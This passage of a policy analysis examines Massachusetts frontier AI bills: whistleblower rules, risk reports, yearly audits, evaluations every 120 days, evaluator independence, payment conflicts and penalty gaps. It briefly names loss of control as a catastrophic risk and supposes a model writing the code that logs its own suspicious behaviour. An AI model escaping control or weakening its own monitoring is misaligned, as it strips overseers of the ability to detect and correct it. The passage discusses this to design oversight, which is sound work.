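Developers may not punish a covered employee for reporting what the employee has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the chapter or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any who are accused.

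These protections could matter a good deal in court. If an employee told the attorney general that the company had skipped a biological weapons test and lost her job a month later, she would have to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge could order temporary relief while the case continued, and the company could not suspend that order by appealing. However, the July print did not define "covered employee", and amendment 471, which the Massachusetts Legislature published a week later, uses the narrow definition from S.2630.

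John Basl, a philosopher at Northeastern University, told the State House News Service that catastrophic risks are important but "a pretty narrow slice" of the dangers. He worried that voters would see a law like this, conclude that AI was now safe, and put less pressure on lawmakers over discrimination, privacy and jobs. The bill addresses none of those, so his concern is reasonable, but it supports passing additional laws more than rejecting this one.

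### Section 153: a commission to study audits

Section 153 of S.3178 would have set up a commission to study outside checks instead of requiring them. The attorney general or a designee would have chaired it. The Senate president and the House speaker would each have appointed one member, and the governor six, including people with experience in compliance auditing, AI development and AI safety.

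Their main task was to find out whether the state could feasibly require large developers to hire third-party auditors, and what the effects would be. The Legislature gave these auditors two possible jobs, verifying that a developer followed its framework and assessing whether its safeguards adequately addressed catastrophic risk. Section 153 uses the word "auditors" throughout, but the second job is much of what independent evaluators do, so the study would have covered independent evaluations as well as compliance audits.

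The commission also had to consider how much computing power, revenue or research spending should bring a company under closer scrutiny. Its other subjects were the size of the risks and whether they could be measured, existing safety standards, methods for testing safeguards, what other states did and the cost of a system of audits.

These subjects match, almost item for item, the description of Virginia's study in the letter from CCIA and SIIA, which reached the House nine days before S.3178 appeared. The trade groups may have influenced the Senate, or both may have drawn on the Virginia law. The letter also includes the question of whether a state agency should license the outside checkers, which section 153 omits.

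The commission had to report by 1 March 2027 and include draft legislation. Even if the bill had been signed in August 2026, that would have left only about seven months to appoint eight people and settle questions on which the industry and its critics disagreed. Any requirement based on the report would then have needed a new bill. On 23 July, senators replaced the commission with the audit and evaluation requirements of amendment 471.

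### The MassINC poll

On 20 July, two days before the Senate was due to begin debate, the MassINC Polling Group released a poll on AI rules. Anthropic, which had already endorsed the safety provisions, paid for the poll. The State House News Service reported that MassINC had first planned to release it on 8 July, which turned out to be the day of the House vote, but changed the date on 1 July.

The MassINC Polling Group surveyed 1,264 registered voters by telephone, text message and online between 23 June and 1 July for its *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026). The margin of error is 3.7 percentage points. The main question described a Massachusetts proposal that would require the largest AI companies to assess catastrophic risks, make their safety plans public and report serious incidents to the attorney general, or face penalties. It then gave examples of the risks, including nuclear and biological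 harms, large cyberattacks and events causing mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Of those asked, 51% strongly supported the proposal, 24% somewhat supported it, 13% opposed it, and 12% did not know or would not answer.

A gap of 75% to 13% is far too large to be due to sampling error. Respondents also didn't simply agree to every proposal, since only 50% supported a fund for AI companies and research, and 31% opposed it. The poll is decent evidence that Massachusetts voters like the idea of disclosure rules with penalties when it is described to them.

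The poll is much weaker evidence about the bill itself. Because about 81% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the legislature's efforts, most were reacting to a two-sentence description. That description mentioned mass casualties but no costs or objections, and it followed a question about whether unregulated AI could enable the same kinds of disaster. A version that included the trade groups' case might well have produced a smaller majority. Asked to name their main concern in their own words, 32% of voters who were worried about AI mentioned jobs and the economy, about twice as many as mentioned misuse or AI taking over.

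Steve Koczela, MassINC's president, told the State House News Service that the findings meant S.3178 was popular. The interviews ended fifteen days before S.3178 came out, but its disclosure rules are close to those in the question. GBH reported that three-quarters of voters favored regulations that would create a commission, but the question behind that figure did not mention a commission.

The poll also had no question about outside audits or evaluations, although the June draft already contained both. The closest item, with 85% support, was a requirement that companies themselves regularly check whether their systems could cause very serious harm.

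## July 2026: what evaluators would have to do, and how often

The 16 July draft from the Senate Committee on Ways and Means proposed only a study of outside checks. The Massachusetts Legislature lists Senator Michael Rush among the 16 committee members who voted for it, with none against. A week later, Rush's Amendment 471 struck out the study commission and instead required large frontier developers to publish a risk report and undergo a yearly compliance audit and regular independent evaluations. The evaluations would take place at least every 120 days, rather than the 180 allowed by the June draft and the failed House amendment.

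The Senate adopted amendment 471 during the two days of debate that ended early on 24 July. The Massachusetts Senate's *Economic Development Bill* (2026), a press release, lists it among the changes made on the floor, but neither the release nor MAPC's summary mentions any argument over it. A partial list of floor actions on PolicyRisk, a private bill-tracking site, shows roll calls on amendment 14, which passed 31 to 8, and amendment 343, which failed 5 to 34. Senators adopted many others without a recorded vote. Amendment 471 probably passed that way too, so there may be no record of how many senators support the evaluations in particular.

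The Senate then reprinted the full bill, including the adopted amendments, as S.3228. Descriptions of the passed bill match the amendment. MAPC mentions the risk report and the yearly audit, the press release describes audits and "independent safety testing every four months", and Mendelsohn describes evaluators testing the most capable models. The details below come from the version of the amendment that the Massachusetts Legislature printed on 23 July as S.3224.

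Rush's amendment also changed the whistleblower rules. For example, a developer could not discriminate against "any person" who had made a disclosure under the chapter. This may protect people outside the narrow definition of a covered employee, because any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to the attorney general. An engineer outside the safety team who reported stolen model weights that way could at least argue that the rule protected them.

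### The developer's risk report

The risk report must cover every frontier model the company has released, and any model in internal use whose capabilities "materially exceed" those of all its released models. If a company sells one model and keeps a much stronger one for its own programmers, the report must cover both. The company can leave out an internal model that is only about as capable as the one on sale. The amendment does not define a material difference, so the company is the first to judge whether an internal model must be included.

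The amendment refers to "internally deployed" models, but the Massachusetts Legislature's July print defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. Under a strict reading, no model could be internally deployed. The intention is clear enough that a court would probably read the phrase as "used internally", but a one-line definition would remove the doubt.

For each type of catastrophic risk, the report must summarize what the company's tests show about its models' capabilities and how those capabilities have changed since the last report. It must also describe the company's main *threat models*, which are accounts of how harm could occur, such as a lone amateur using a model to make a pathogen. The company then explains how its models' observed capabilities bear on each threat model and what safeguards it has put in place.

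Finally, the company must assess the risk that remains after those safeguards, with enough evidence and reasoning "to allow a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion". For example, a company that rates its model's biological risk as low would need to explain what its testers attempted, how much the model helped them, and why the results support that rating.

However, the company can black out parts of the report to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the material. If a company withholds the success rate of its biological tests on public safety grounds, the reasonable person may be unable to reach any conclusion. The evaluator, who can see the original, then has to do the checking.

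The company must renew the report at least every 180 days and compare each risk level with the previous one. The amendment sets no scale for those levels, so one company might use "low", "medium" and "high" while another gives probabilities. Readers could therefore follow a single company over time more easily than compare two companies.

### The yearly compliance audit

The audit closely resembles the Illinois one. The auditor checks compliance with section 2 of the chapter, which contains the duties on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries about internal use, and false statements.

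Rush's amendment expressly removes the risk report from the audit, even though section 2 requires companies to publish one. This avoids paying two outsiders to review the same document. The auditor can still address a lie in the risk report, because the audit covers the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company reported that tests showed its model could not help with nerve agents, but its own records showed that it could, the auditor could report a violation.

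The auditor would not check whether the company had hired an evaluator on time, because that duty falls outside section 2, as do incident reporting and the whistleblower rules. The attorney general would have to notice a missed evaluation, which should be easy in most cases because the public report would be missing too.

As in Illinois, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It must keep the full version for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

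### What an evaluation must cover

An independent evaluation begins with the evaluator's own assessment of each type of catastrophic risk. The evaluator must consider what the models can do, how someone could use them to cause harm, and how well the developer's safeguards work. The definition of catastrophic risk seems to cover three types: help with weapons, escape from control, and crimes or cyberattacks committed without human supervision. The amendment does not specify whether chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are one type or four. A company could treat them as one, although assessing biological risks requires different expertise from assessing nuclear risks.

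The evaluator must also assess how far the models can automate AI research and development, and whether this increases catastrophic risk or makes it harder to monitor, assess or reduce. The developer's framework has to describe how the company assesses the same thing, so the evaluator provides a second opinion. Even a model that can't help anyone build a weapon could raise this problem. For example, it might write most of the code for training its successor, including the code that logs suspicious behavior. The evaluator would then need to consider how much this speeds up the research and whether anyone at the company still checks the logging code.

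Next comes the critique of the developer's latest risk report. The evaluator has to assess:

- whether the published information is adequate and complete;
- how rigorous the company's method is;
- whether its redactions are appropriate, and how much they matter;
- whether the evaluator disagrees with any of its claims, including the overall level of each risk.

Suppose a company rates the risk of unsupervised cyberattacks as low because its model broke into only 2 of 40 practice networks. The evaluator finds that the company stopped each attempt after an hour, and that the model breaks into 19 when given a day. The evaluator would have to report the weakness in the method and disagree with the rating.

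The other required contents help readers judge the evaluator. The report must list the people involved, the method used, the information reviewed, and any conflicts of interest and the procedures for managing them. The lead evaluator must sign it.

The Senate's press release calls this "in-depth, independent safety testing", but the amendment requires an assessment and does not expressly require tests. An evaluator could read the developer's results, ask some questions and write an opinion. That would be a much weaker check than testing, because the evaluator could miss whatever the developer's tests had missed. The disclosure of methods gives some protection, since readers could see that the evaluator ran no tests. If senators want testing, requiring it in the text would be safer.

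Evaluations also appear to cover more models than risk reports do. The duty applies to "the developer's frontier models", without the risk report's exception for weaker internal ones, so an evaluation could include an old model in storage. In practice, evaluators would probably spend most of their effort on the strongest models, as the access rules suggest.

### What the evaluator could see

Evaluators would get access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work. The amendment specifically includes the developer's most capable frontier models and unredacted versions of everything published under the chapter. That covers the framework, the risk report and, on a natural reading, earlier audits and evaluations. If so, a new evaluator could read a predecessor's full findings rather than only the public version.

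An evaluator may also ask relevant questions about the models, the likelihood of catastrophic risks and the safeguards, and the developer must give reasonable responses. The auditor has no express right to ask questions or use the models. This difference makes sense because an auditor can learn a good deal from records of what the company did, while an evaluator may need to ask why the engineers trust a particular safeguard.

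The amendment does not specify whether access to a model means using the same product as any customer, receiving a version with its safeguards switched off and examining its internal workings, or something in between. But it requires evaluators to consider both capabilities and safeguards, and if a model refuses every question about pathogens, an outsider cannot easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards are blocking the answer. An evaluator could therefore make a good case that a version without safeguards is reasonably necessary. The developer might reply that its own test results are enough, and the amendment has no procedure for settling such a dispute quickly.

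The developer may impose reasonable security rules of the kind Illinois allows for auditors, such as requiring work on its premises and limiting notes and copies. Some of these rules are clearly sensible, because a laboratory that holds a full record of a model's instructions for making a nerve agent has created a new hazard.

The same rules could also make an evaluation much worse. Reading a framework without taking notes is inconvenient, but an evaluator who ran 5,000 test questions without keeping the answers could not check the scoring later. The word "reasonable" should rule out a restriction that severe. The amendment allows a sensible compromise, in which the records stay on the company's computers and the evaluator can return to them.

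### Dividing the work and publishing the results

A developer may split an evaluation among several outside evaluators, by type of risk or by task. It could hire a biosecurity laboratory for weapons, a computer security firm for cyberattacks, and a third group for loss of control, AI research and the critique of the risk report. Few organizations are likely to be expert in all of these. Together, the evaluators must perform every required duty. Each must meet the rules on independence and qualifications and state exactly what it covered.

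A company probably couldn't rotate the subjects, evaluating weapons in January, cyberattacks in May and loss of control in September, because every evaluation has to cover each category of catastrophic risk. But if different evaluators cover different categories, nobody has to assess their findings together. If a security firm finds that a model can break into laboratory networks, and a biosecurity team finds that it can redesign a virus once it has the right data, the combined danger may be greater than either report suggests. A developer could address this by asking one evaluator to read the others' work.

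Each evaluator must release a public version of its report within 30 days of delivering the full report to the developer, which must then post a link to the public version. Because the evaluator publishes it, the developer cannot quietly shelve a bad result. The amendment sets no deadline for delivering the full report, so unless the contract sets one, a developer and its evaluator could spend months discussing a draft before the 30 days began.

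The public version may be redacted only on the grounds that apply to the developer's own documents, which do not include embarrassment. It is less clear who decides what to redact, because the rule lets a developer redact documents it publishes, but the evaluator publishes this one. If an evaluator wants to publish the number of networks a model broke into and the company calls that number a trade secret, the amendment does not settle who prevails. The company would be in a stronger position if it had already made the evaluator sign a confidentiality agreement.

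### How many evaluations a year

A developer must engage an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report. It must also conduct an evaluation at least once every 120 days, whether or not it has published a new report.

The table shows the latest dates that satisfy both time limits, in days from the first risk report. For simplicity, it assumes each evaluation happens on the day the developer engages the evaluator.

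| Interval between risk reports | Days on which reports appear | Latest days for evaluations | Evaluations in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 0, 180, 360 | 30, 150, 210, 330 | 4 |
| 120 days | 0, 120, 240, 360 | 30, 150, 270 | 3 |
| 60 days | 0, 60, 120, 180, 240, 300, 360 | 30, 90, 150, 210, 270, 330 | 6 |

A developer that reports every 180 days needs at least about four evaluations a year, whatever dates it chooses. The evaluation after the first report must happen by day 30, and the one after the second report cannot happen before day 180. That gap is at least 150 days, longer than the 120 allowed, so the developer must fit another evaluation in between. The same happens after every report, which makes two evaluations every 180 days, or slightly more than four a year.

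A company that publishes a risk report every 120 days needs only about three evaluations a year, because each evaluation meets both timing requirements. It can therefore avoid one evaluation a year by writing one more report. Most companies would probably do this, since they write the reports themselves but have to pay outsiders for the evaluations.

The slower schedule also wastes some effort. In the evaluation on day 150, the evaluator has to critique a risk report that the company will replace 30 days later. Another evaluation follows on day 210, so an evaluator who needed two months for the work would finish the first just as the second began. Changing the reporting interval from 180 days to 120 would remove the overlap without allowing longer gaps between evaluations.

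As the last row of the table shows, a company that updated its risk report every 60 days would need an evaluation after each update under the bill's plain wording. This would make it more expensive to inform the public more often than the law requires. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the 30-day rule only to the reports the law requires.

Other readings are possible. The press release's phrase "every four months" implies only three evaluations a year. A developer might also argue that three are enough if it signs a year-long contract with an evaluator, because it would already have engaged one whenever a risk report came out. It could then schedule evaluations for days 30, 150 and 270, leaving a report published on day 180 unexamined for 90 days. This reading fits the words less well, because the amendment seems to tie a particular evaluation to each report, but it is not absurd. The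 attorney general, who may write regulations under the chapter, could settle the point.

The requirement to conduct an evaluation once every 120 days is also unclear, because the developer could count from one start to the next or from one delivery to the next. The choice hardly changes the number of evaluations over several years, but it could greatly affect how soon outsiders look at a new model.

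### Release does not wait for an evaluation

Neither amendment 471 nor the rest of the chapter requires a developer to wait for an independent evaluation before releasing a model. The only document tied to a release is the transparency report. In it, a large developer must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but it can say that none did if that is true.

Suppose evaluators finish their work on 1 March and the company releases a much more capable model the next day. The next evaluation, counted from 1 March, is due by 29 June. If it only has to begin by then, takes 45 days and becomes public 30 days after delivery, the first required outside assessment of the new model will be published on 12 September, more than six months after the model's release.

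The actual delay could be much shorter. A risk report might be due soon after the release, or the company might invite evaluators early and have them finish before the public launch. The company could also promise in its framework not to release any model without an outside evaluation, and the chapter would then require it to keep that promise.

A regular schedule has the advantage over a check at release that it can cover models in internal use. A company that kept its strongest model private for a year would still have to let evaluators assess it. But the schedule is a poor fit for a product that reaches millions of people on its first day. The evaluation is more like a recurring inspection of the company's models than a test each one must pass.

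### When the duties would start

Amendment 471 contains inconsistent start dates. Under the July print, the AI chapter would have taken effect on 1 January 2028. The amendment changed that date to 1 July 2027, but it also added separate clauses under which the audit and evaluation requirements take effect on the later of 1 January 2027 or 180 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer. For a company that already qualifies, the evaluation requirements would seem to take effect six months before the chapter that contains them.

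There are at least three ways to read this:

- The audit and evaluation requirements start in January 2027, because the clauses about them are more specific than the one about the whole chapter.
- They start on 1 July 2027, because a requirement cannot operate before the definitions it relies on.
- They start on 28 December 2027, because no company can "qualify" as a large frontier developer until that term has legal force on 1 July, and the 180 days run from then.

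The second reading seems the most natural because, if evaluations began in January, evaluators would have to review a risk report before the law required it or defined the company writing it. But the second reading leaves the January date with no effect for existing large developers, and courts generally try to avoid that. A developer that wanted more time could reasonably argue for December.

A separate clause would make the first risk report due 180 days after the effective date of the *act*, meaning the whole economic development bill, or 180 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. The House bill includes an emergency declaration, which is intended to avoid a delay before the law takes effect. If that declaration survived and the governor signed the bill on 15 January 2027, the first report from an existing large developer could be due on 14 July, two weeks after the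 chapter took effect. The January date for evaluations would already have passed when she signed.

The clause about the first risk report also mistakenly cites subsection (c), which covers the transparency report, instead of the new subsection "(c 1/2)". This is unlikely to mislead anyone because the clause explicitly mentions the risk report.

S.3228 probably does not resolve the conflict over dates, because it reprints the July text with the amendments included, and a reprint would normally keep both dates. MAPC's summary gives no start date for the AI chapter. The conference committee could fix this by choosing one date for the chapter, requiring the first risk report some months later, and starting the evaluations after that. It might also move up the attorney general's standards for evaluators, which are not due until a year after the act takes effect. If the act is signed in January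 2027, the standards would be due in January 2028, when evaluators could already have been working for six months or more.

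## July 2026: who may evaluate, who pays and what the state could do

Under amendment 471, each large frontier developer would choose the outsiders who assess its models and would usually pay them. Evaluators in general "audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them", according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). This arrangement creates a conflict of interest, which the amendment tries to limit with rules on independence and payment that also cover compliance auditors.

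### The independence test

The version of the amendment printed by the Massachusetts Legislature prohibits an evaluator from having any "financial, operational or management dependence" on the developer or its affiliates. It also prohibits the developer from controlling the evaluator's conclusions, and it requires both parties to ensure this through contract terms and conflict-of-interest policies. A good contract might, for example, bar the developer from canceling an evaluation after seeing a draft.

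Management dependence is fairly easy to recognize, for instance if the developer appoints the evaluator's directors. Operational dependence is harder to recognize because every evaluator needs the developer to supply the model. Access to the model alone can't count as dependence, or no evaluator would qualify as independent. An evaluator that also ran all its analysis on the developer's computers would be much closer to being operationally dependent.

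This problem arose in 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated a hack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of $400,000 in AI tokens, the units of text by which companies bill for model use. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for them. This need not have affected METR's findings, but under amendment 471 someone would have to decide whether free tokens are part of the access a developer must give, a form of payment, or a kind of dependence. Buying the tokens from a rival would avoid the question, but it could mean sending one company's secrets to another.

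Unlike the Illinois law, the Massachusetts test does not expressly rule out every financial interest. An evaluator that owned $50,000 of a developer's shares could argue that it did not depend on those shares.

The amendment also does not expressly stop an evaluator from selling the developer other services. An evaluator could charge $2 million for advice on safeguards and then $300,000 to assess the safeguards it had recommended. A federal law passed in 2002, after the Enron scandal, bans accounting firms from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit. A similar ban would be easy to add to the amendment.

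Before accepting any engagement, the evaluator must certify in writing to the developer and the attorney general that it is independent. The certificate must list:

- who is funding the engagement and what the evaluator will be paid;
- any other current or recent work for the developer or its affiliates;
- any other facts that could reasonably be expected to bear on its independence.

The last item is broad enough to cover an evaluator whose main donor owns a large stake in the developer. But the attorney general has no express power to reject an evaluator after reading the certificate, and nobody has to publish it. A journalist might get a certificate through a public records request, because the chapter's own exemption covers incident reports, employee reports and assessments of internal use, but not these certificates.

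The chapter also has no penalty for an evaluator that lies on the certificate, since its fines apply only to developers. Senator Finegold's first draft, S.37, would have let the attorney general sue outside investigators who broke the rules, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's summary. Under amendment 471, the attorney general would have to rely on general laws against fraud or deceptive business practices.

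### The payment rule

A developer may pay its evaluator "reasonable market rates" if the attorney general has not established another source of funding. Neither the payment nor its amount can depend on the results, so a developer cannot offer a bonus for a low risk rating or withhold the last installment because the rating was high.

The condition about other funding is badly drafted. Elsewhere, the amendment describes public or pooled money as a supplement to evaluators' other income, but the payment rule treats it as a replacement. If evaluations cost $10 million a year and the state created a fund of $500,000, the rule, read literally, would no longer let developers pay, and evaluators would be $9.5 million short. A court would probably avoid that result. Lawmakers could prevent the dispute by letting developers pay whatever the fund does not cover.

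The amendment permits fees, so an ordinary fee cannot by itself amount to financial dependence. But the amendment does not specify how large a share of an evaluator's income can come from one developer. Under the international ethics code for accountants, if a public company provides more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm needs an outside review of its work, and after five years it must generally give up the client.

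A specialist evaluator of frontier models would struggle to keep each client's share of its income below 15%, as the accountants' standard requires. Even if all five companies in the San Francisco Public Press's count hired the same evaluator and paid equal fees, each would provide 20% of its income from this work. The share would fall below 15% only with at least seven equal clients. To meet the standard, an evaluator would need substantial income from elsewhere, such as grants, government contracts or work for other industries.

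An evaluator that relies on repeat fees from a few developers may not meet the Massachusetts test. If losing one client would force it to close, it fails on the ordinary meaning of "financial dependence". If the attorney general applied that meaning strictly, few specialists might qualify. A looser reading would let more of them work but leave the main conflict of interest in place.

The ban on paying for results does not remove that conflict, because a developer can pay the full fee for a harsh report and hire someone else next time. With three or four evaluations due each year, it would have frequent chances to switch. An evaluator that lost its contract might invoke the rule against discriminating against "any person" who makes a disclosure under the chapter, but that claim would be hard to support, because a developer can have many legitimate reasons to change evaluators.

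### Evidence from bond ratings and pollution audits

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest because bond issuers pay for their ratings. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that when Moody's charged issuers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors, Moody's tended to give the same bonds higher ratings. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated among bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the agency had more reason to please the issuer.

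*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

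Both studies suggest that the payment rule in amendment 471 is too weak, though neither comparison is perfect. A second team can measure the smoke from the same chimney, but there is no equally simple way to check whether a model would help someone make a weapon, so leniency is harder to catch. But evaluators must publish their methods, and once a model is on sale, other researchers can test it and embarrass an evaluator who missed something obvious. That check is much weaker for internal models and redacted results.

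An evaluator that wanted to please a client could also understate the danger without falsifying anything. It could spend two days on a difficult test instead of ten, or describe a worrying result as "inconclusive".

The Gujarat researchers changed several things at once, so their results do not show how much of the improvement came from the central pool. This matters for Massachusetts, where the attorney general might arrange pooled funding but the developer would still choose the evaluator. An evaluator paid from a pool would want the developer to choose it again. Random assignment from a list of qualified evaluators would probably do more than pooled funding, as would multi-year contracts that a developer could not end without good cause.

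Another option is a public body that does not need developers' fees. In November 2026, New York announced a state-backed research center at Binghamton University that will independently study and test AI systems, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026). Amendment 471 does not limit evaluators to private organizations, so a similar center could serve as an evaluator in Massachusetts if it met the independence test.

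### The attorney general's plan for evaluators

The amendment gives the attorney general the job of building up a supply of evaluators, in consultation with universities, nonprofits and industry. The plan has five parts:

- publish standards for who qualifies as an evaluator;
- explore a licensing system;
- provide public money or arrange pooled funding, if lawmakers appropriate the money;
- support new organizations that want to become evaluators;
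- study whether licensed evaluators could also check models for lesser harms, such as injuries and property damage below the catastrophic threshold.

The attorney general would have to publish standards but would only have to explore licensing. Amendment 471 itself provides no money for the proposed funding or the new organizations, so those parts could go largely unimplemented.

The standards matter a good deal because the amendment sets out no qualifications for evaluators, though it expressly requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and experience with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. When a developer splits the work, each evaluator must meet "the independence and qualification requirements of this section", but the section never says what those qualifications are. Until the standards appear, a developer could try to hire a firm that is fully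 independent but knows little about biology or computer security. Even afterwards, the amendment does not plainly require developers to hire only evaluators who meet the standards.

The standards would also cover who can evaluate models but not how, so two qualified evaluators could use quite different tests and reach different conclusions about the same model. The attorney general could probably regulate methods under the chapter's general rulemaking power.

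The office may also rate evaluators, based on the rigor of their published reasoning, the thoroughness of their methods and their record of finding material risks. This could offset some of the pressure to be lenient, because a firm that never found a material risk would struggle to earn a high rating. But the criteria also include feedback from developers, who may dislike the strictest evaluators. The attorney general could reduce that problem by giving developers' feedback little weight.

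The plan would be due one year after the act takes effect. If the bill is signed on 15 January 2027 and keeps the House bill's emergency declaration, the act would take effect immediately and the plan would be due on 15 January 2028. Without the declaration, a new law normally takes effect after 90 days, so the plan would be due in mid-April 2028.

If the evaluation duty began on 1 July 2027, a developer that published its first risk report on 14 July would need one evaluation by 13 August and another by 11 December, assuming each took place on the day the developer engaged the evaluator. Both would come before the plan was due. The standards could come even later, because the deadline is for developing the plan, and publishing the standards is one part of that plan. If the duty began only in late December 2027, as another reading allows, the attorney general might publish the standards before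 the first evaluation.

CCIA and SIIA wanted a study first, which they said should determine whether credible auditors exist, what standards they would use, how to keep their work consistent and whether they need licenses. They cited Connecticut as a model, along with Virginia.

Opponents of the Illinois law also called its audit premature, an objection that *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, treats as weak. The objection is stronger against the Massachusetts evaluations, which would start sooner and need more specialized skills. Still, a study alone would give people little reason to set up an evaluator, while a legal duty would create paying customers. Publishing provisional standards before the first evaluations would answer most of the objection while keeping the requirement.

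California has chosen a more formal system. Its legislature passed SB 813 shortly before 5 September 2026, and Stan reports that the bill provides for certifying independent verifiers by 2028. Albergotti argues that laws like this become outdated almost immediately and that oversight may be too expensive. The risk of becoming outdated is a good reason to put the details in standards that officials can revise. Cost is a weaker objection for the companies that Massachusetts would cover. METR's investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens, which is less than 0.1% of the smallest such company's revenue, though it would be a large expense for a small nonprofit.

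### Penalties and their gaps

A large frontier developer could pay up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general could sue for these penalties. The clause in the 16 July print from the Massachusetts Legislature covers a large developer that

- fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the chapter requires it to publish or transmit;
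- makes a statement that violates the chapter;
- fails to report an incident;
- fails to follow its own framework.

Amendment 471 added the duty to hire an evaluator but did not change this list. A developer that never hires one breaks the law, but the chapter does not clearly set a penalty for doing so.

The attorney general could try to treat the failure as a breach of the duty to publish, because a developer must post a link to the evaluator's public report on its website. But the evaluator publishes the report, and the developer could reply that without a report it had nothing to link to. The audit requirement has the same weakness, because the developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of *receiving* it.

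A developer's framework may give the attorney general a better case. If the developer promises in it to have an outside evaluation every 120 days, it can face a penalty for missing one. As in California, though, a developer can avoid that risk by promising less. A company could also face a penalty for falsely claiming to have had an evaluation. The attorney general might even ask a court to order a developer to hire an evaluator, but the chapter does not expressly provide for such an order.

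These arguments might succeed, but the state should not have to depend on them to enforce the proposal's most distinctive requirement. The conference committee could fix this by adding to the list the failure to obtain a required audit or evaluation. It could also add refusing access to an evaluator and hiring one that is not independent, since the present clause does not clearly cover either.

Smaller frontier developers also have some duties, but these penalties don't apply to them. If a start-up with $40 million in revenue told nobody that its model's weights had been stolen, it would violate the chapter but face none of these fines.

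The fines are modest for large developers. A company that refused to publish three risk reports in a row would owe at most $7 million if each refusal counted as one violation. That is 1.4% of $500 million in annual revenue, or 0.035% of $20 billion. The chapter does not specify whether each further day of delay counts as a new violation. If it does, the total could be considerably higher.

### Publishing a finding without the power to stop a model

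A company would not be in violation just because an evaluator found its model dangerous. Ryan reports that the state could not use the evaluators' findings to halt AI development. If an evaluator concluded that a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the company could post the link, disagree with the conclusion and keep selling the model. But if the company had promised in its framework to withdraw a model at that level of risk, the attorney general could seek a fine for breaking that promise.

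An evaluation could still have legal consequences. If the evaluator finds that the developer's risk report left out most of the relevant tests, the attorney general could use that finding to argue that the developer failed to publish a compliant document.

The evaluation would also make it harder for a company to repeat a false assurance that its model is safe. Like the Illinois act, the chapter excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, which might cover an assurance made before the evaluation. The same statement would be much harder to defend after an evaluator had shown the company evidence to the contrary. An injured person could also cite the report in an ordinary negligence case as proof that the company knew about the danger.

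California's 2025 panel of experts thought publicity could do more than this. It called outside risk assessments "essential" and concluded that, combined with transparency requirements, they could create a "race to the top" in safety practices, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). A bank choosing between two similar models might avoid the one with poor safeguards. Insurers could charge that model's developer more, and the developer's employees could press their managers to fix the safeguards. To avoid public criticism, a developer might also improve its tests before the evaluator arrived.

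The panel also recommended legal protection for outside evaluators, similar to that for people who test computer security. Amendment 471 gives hired evaluators access but contains no such protection for independent researchers. Adding it would make publicity more effective, because researchers who do not depend on the developer's fees could check the official evaluation with less fear of a lawsuit.

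There are good reasons to doubt that publicity would be enough. Most victims of a biological attack would not be the developer's customers, so customers have limited reason to pay for their safety. Some buyers might even choose a model because a report found it unusually good at hacking. Redactions and different rating scales would make companies hard to compare. And a developer that expects a rival to release a similar model next month may decide that some bad headlines would hurt it less than waiting.

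The Gujarat experiment only partly supports relying on publicity. Factories did pollute less after their auditors became more honest, but those auditors reported to a regulator that could punish violations, including by closing a plant. Massachusetts would have the reports but no comparable power. Developers are therefore more likely to respond to publicity by making cheap improvements, such as running a missing test or strengthening a weak safeguard, than by withdrawing a profitable model.

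## August and September 2026: why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disagree

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the Illinois law and its yearly audit, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes, and both would prefer a federal law to separate state laws. They disagree about whether a state should also require developers to have outsiders assess the risks of their models every few months. Google also opposes this requirement, mainly because there is no agreed method for the assessments.

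### What each side argues

Brian Peters, Anthropic's head of North America government affairs, wants an independent evaluator to verify a company's claim that its technology is safe. "AI companies should not be grading their own homework," he said at a Boston event on 29 September, according to Moberg (2026), in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*. Anthropic has called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", Ryan reports.

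This is a good argument for evaluations in particular. A company that sells a model has an obvious reason to rate it as safe, and a compliance audit does not correct for that. But amendment 471 only partly fixes the problem Peters describes, since the company would still choose and pay its evaluator.

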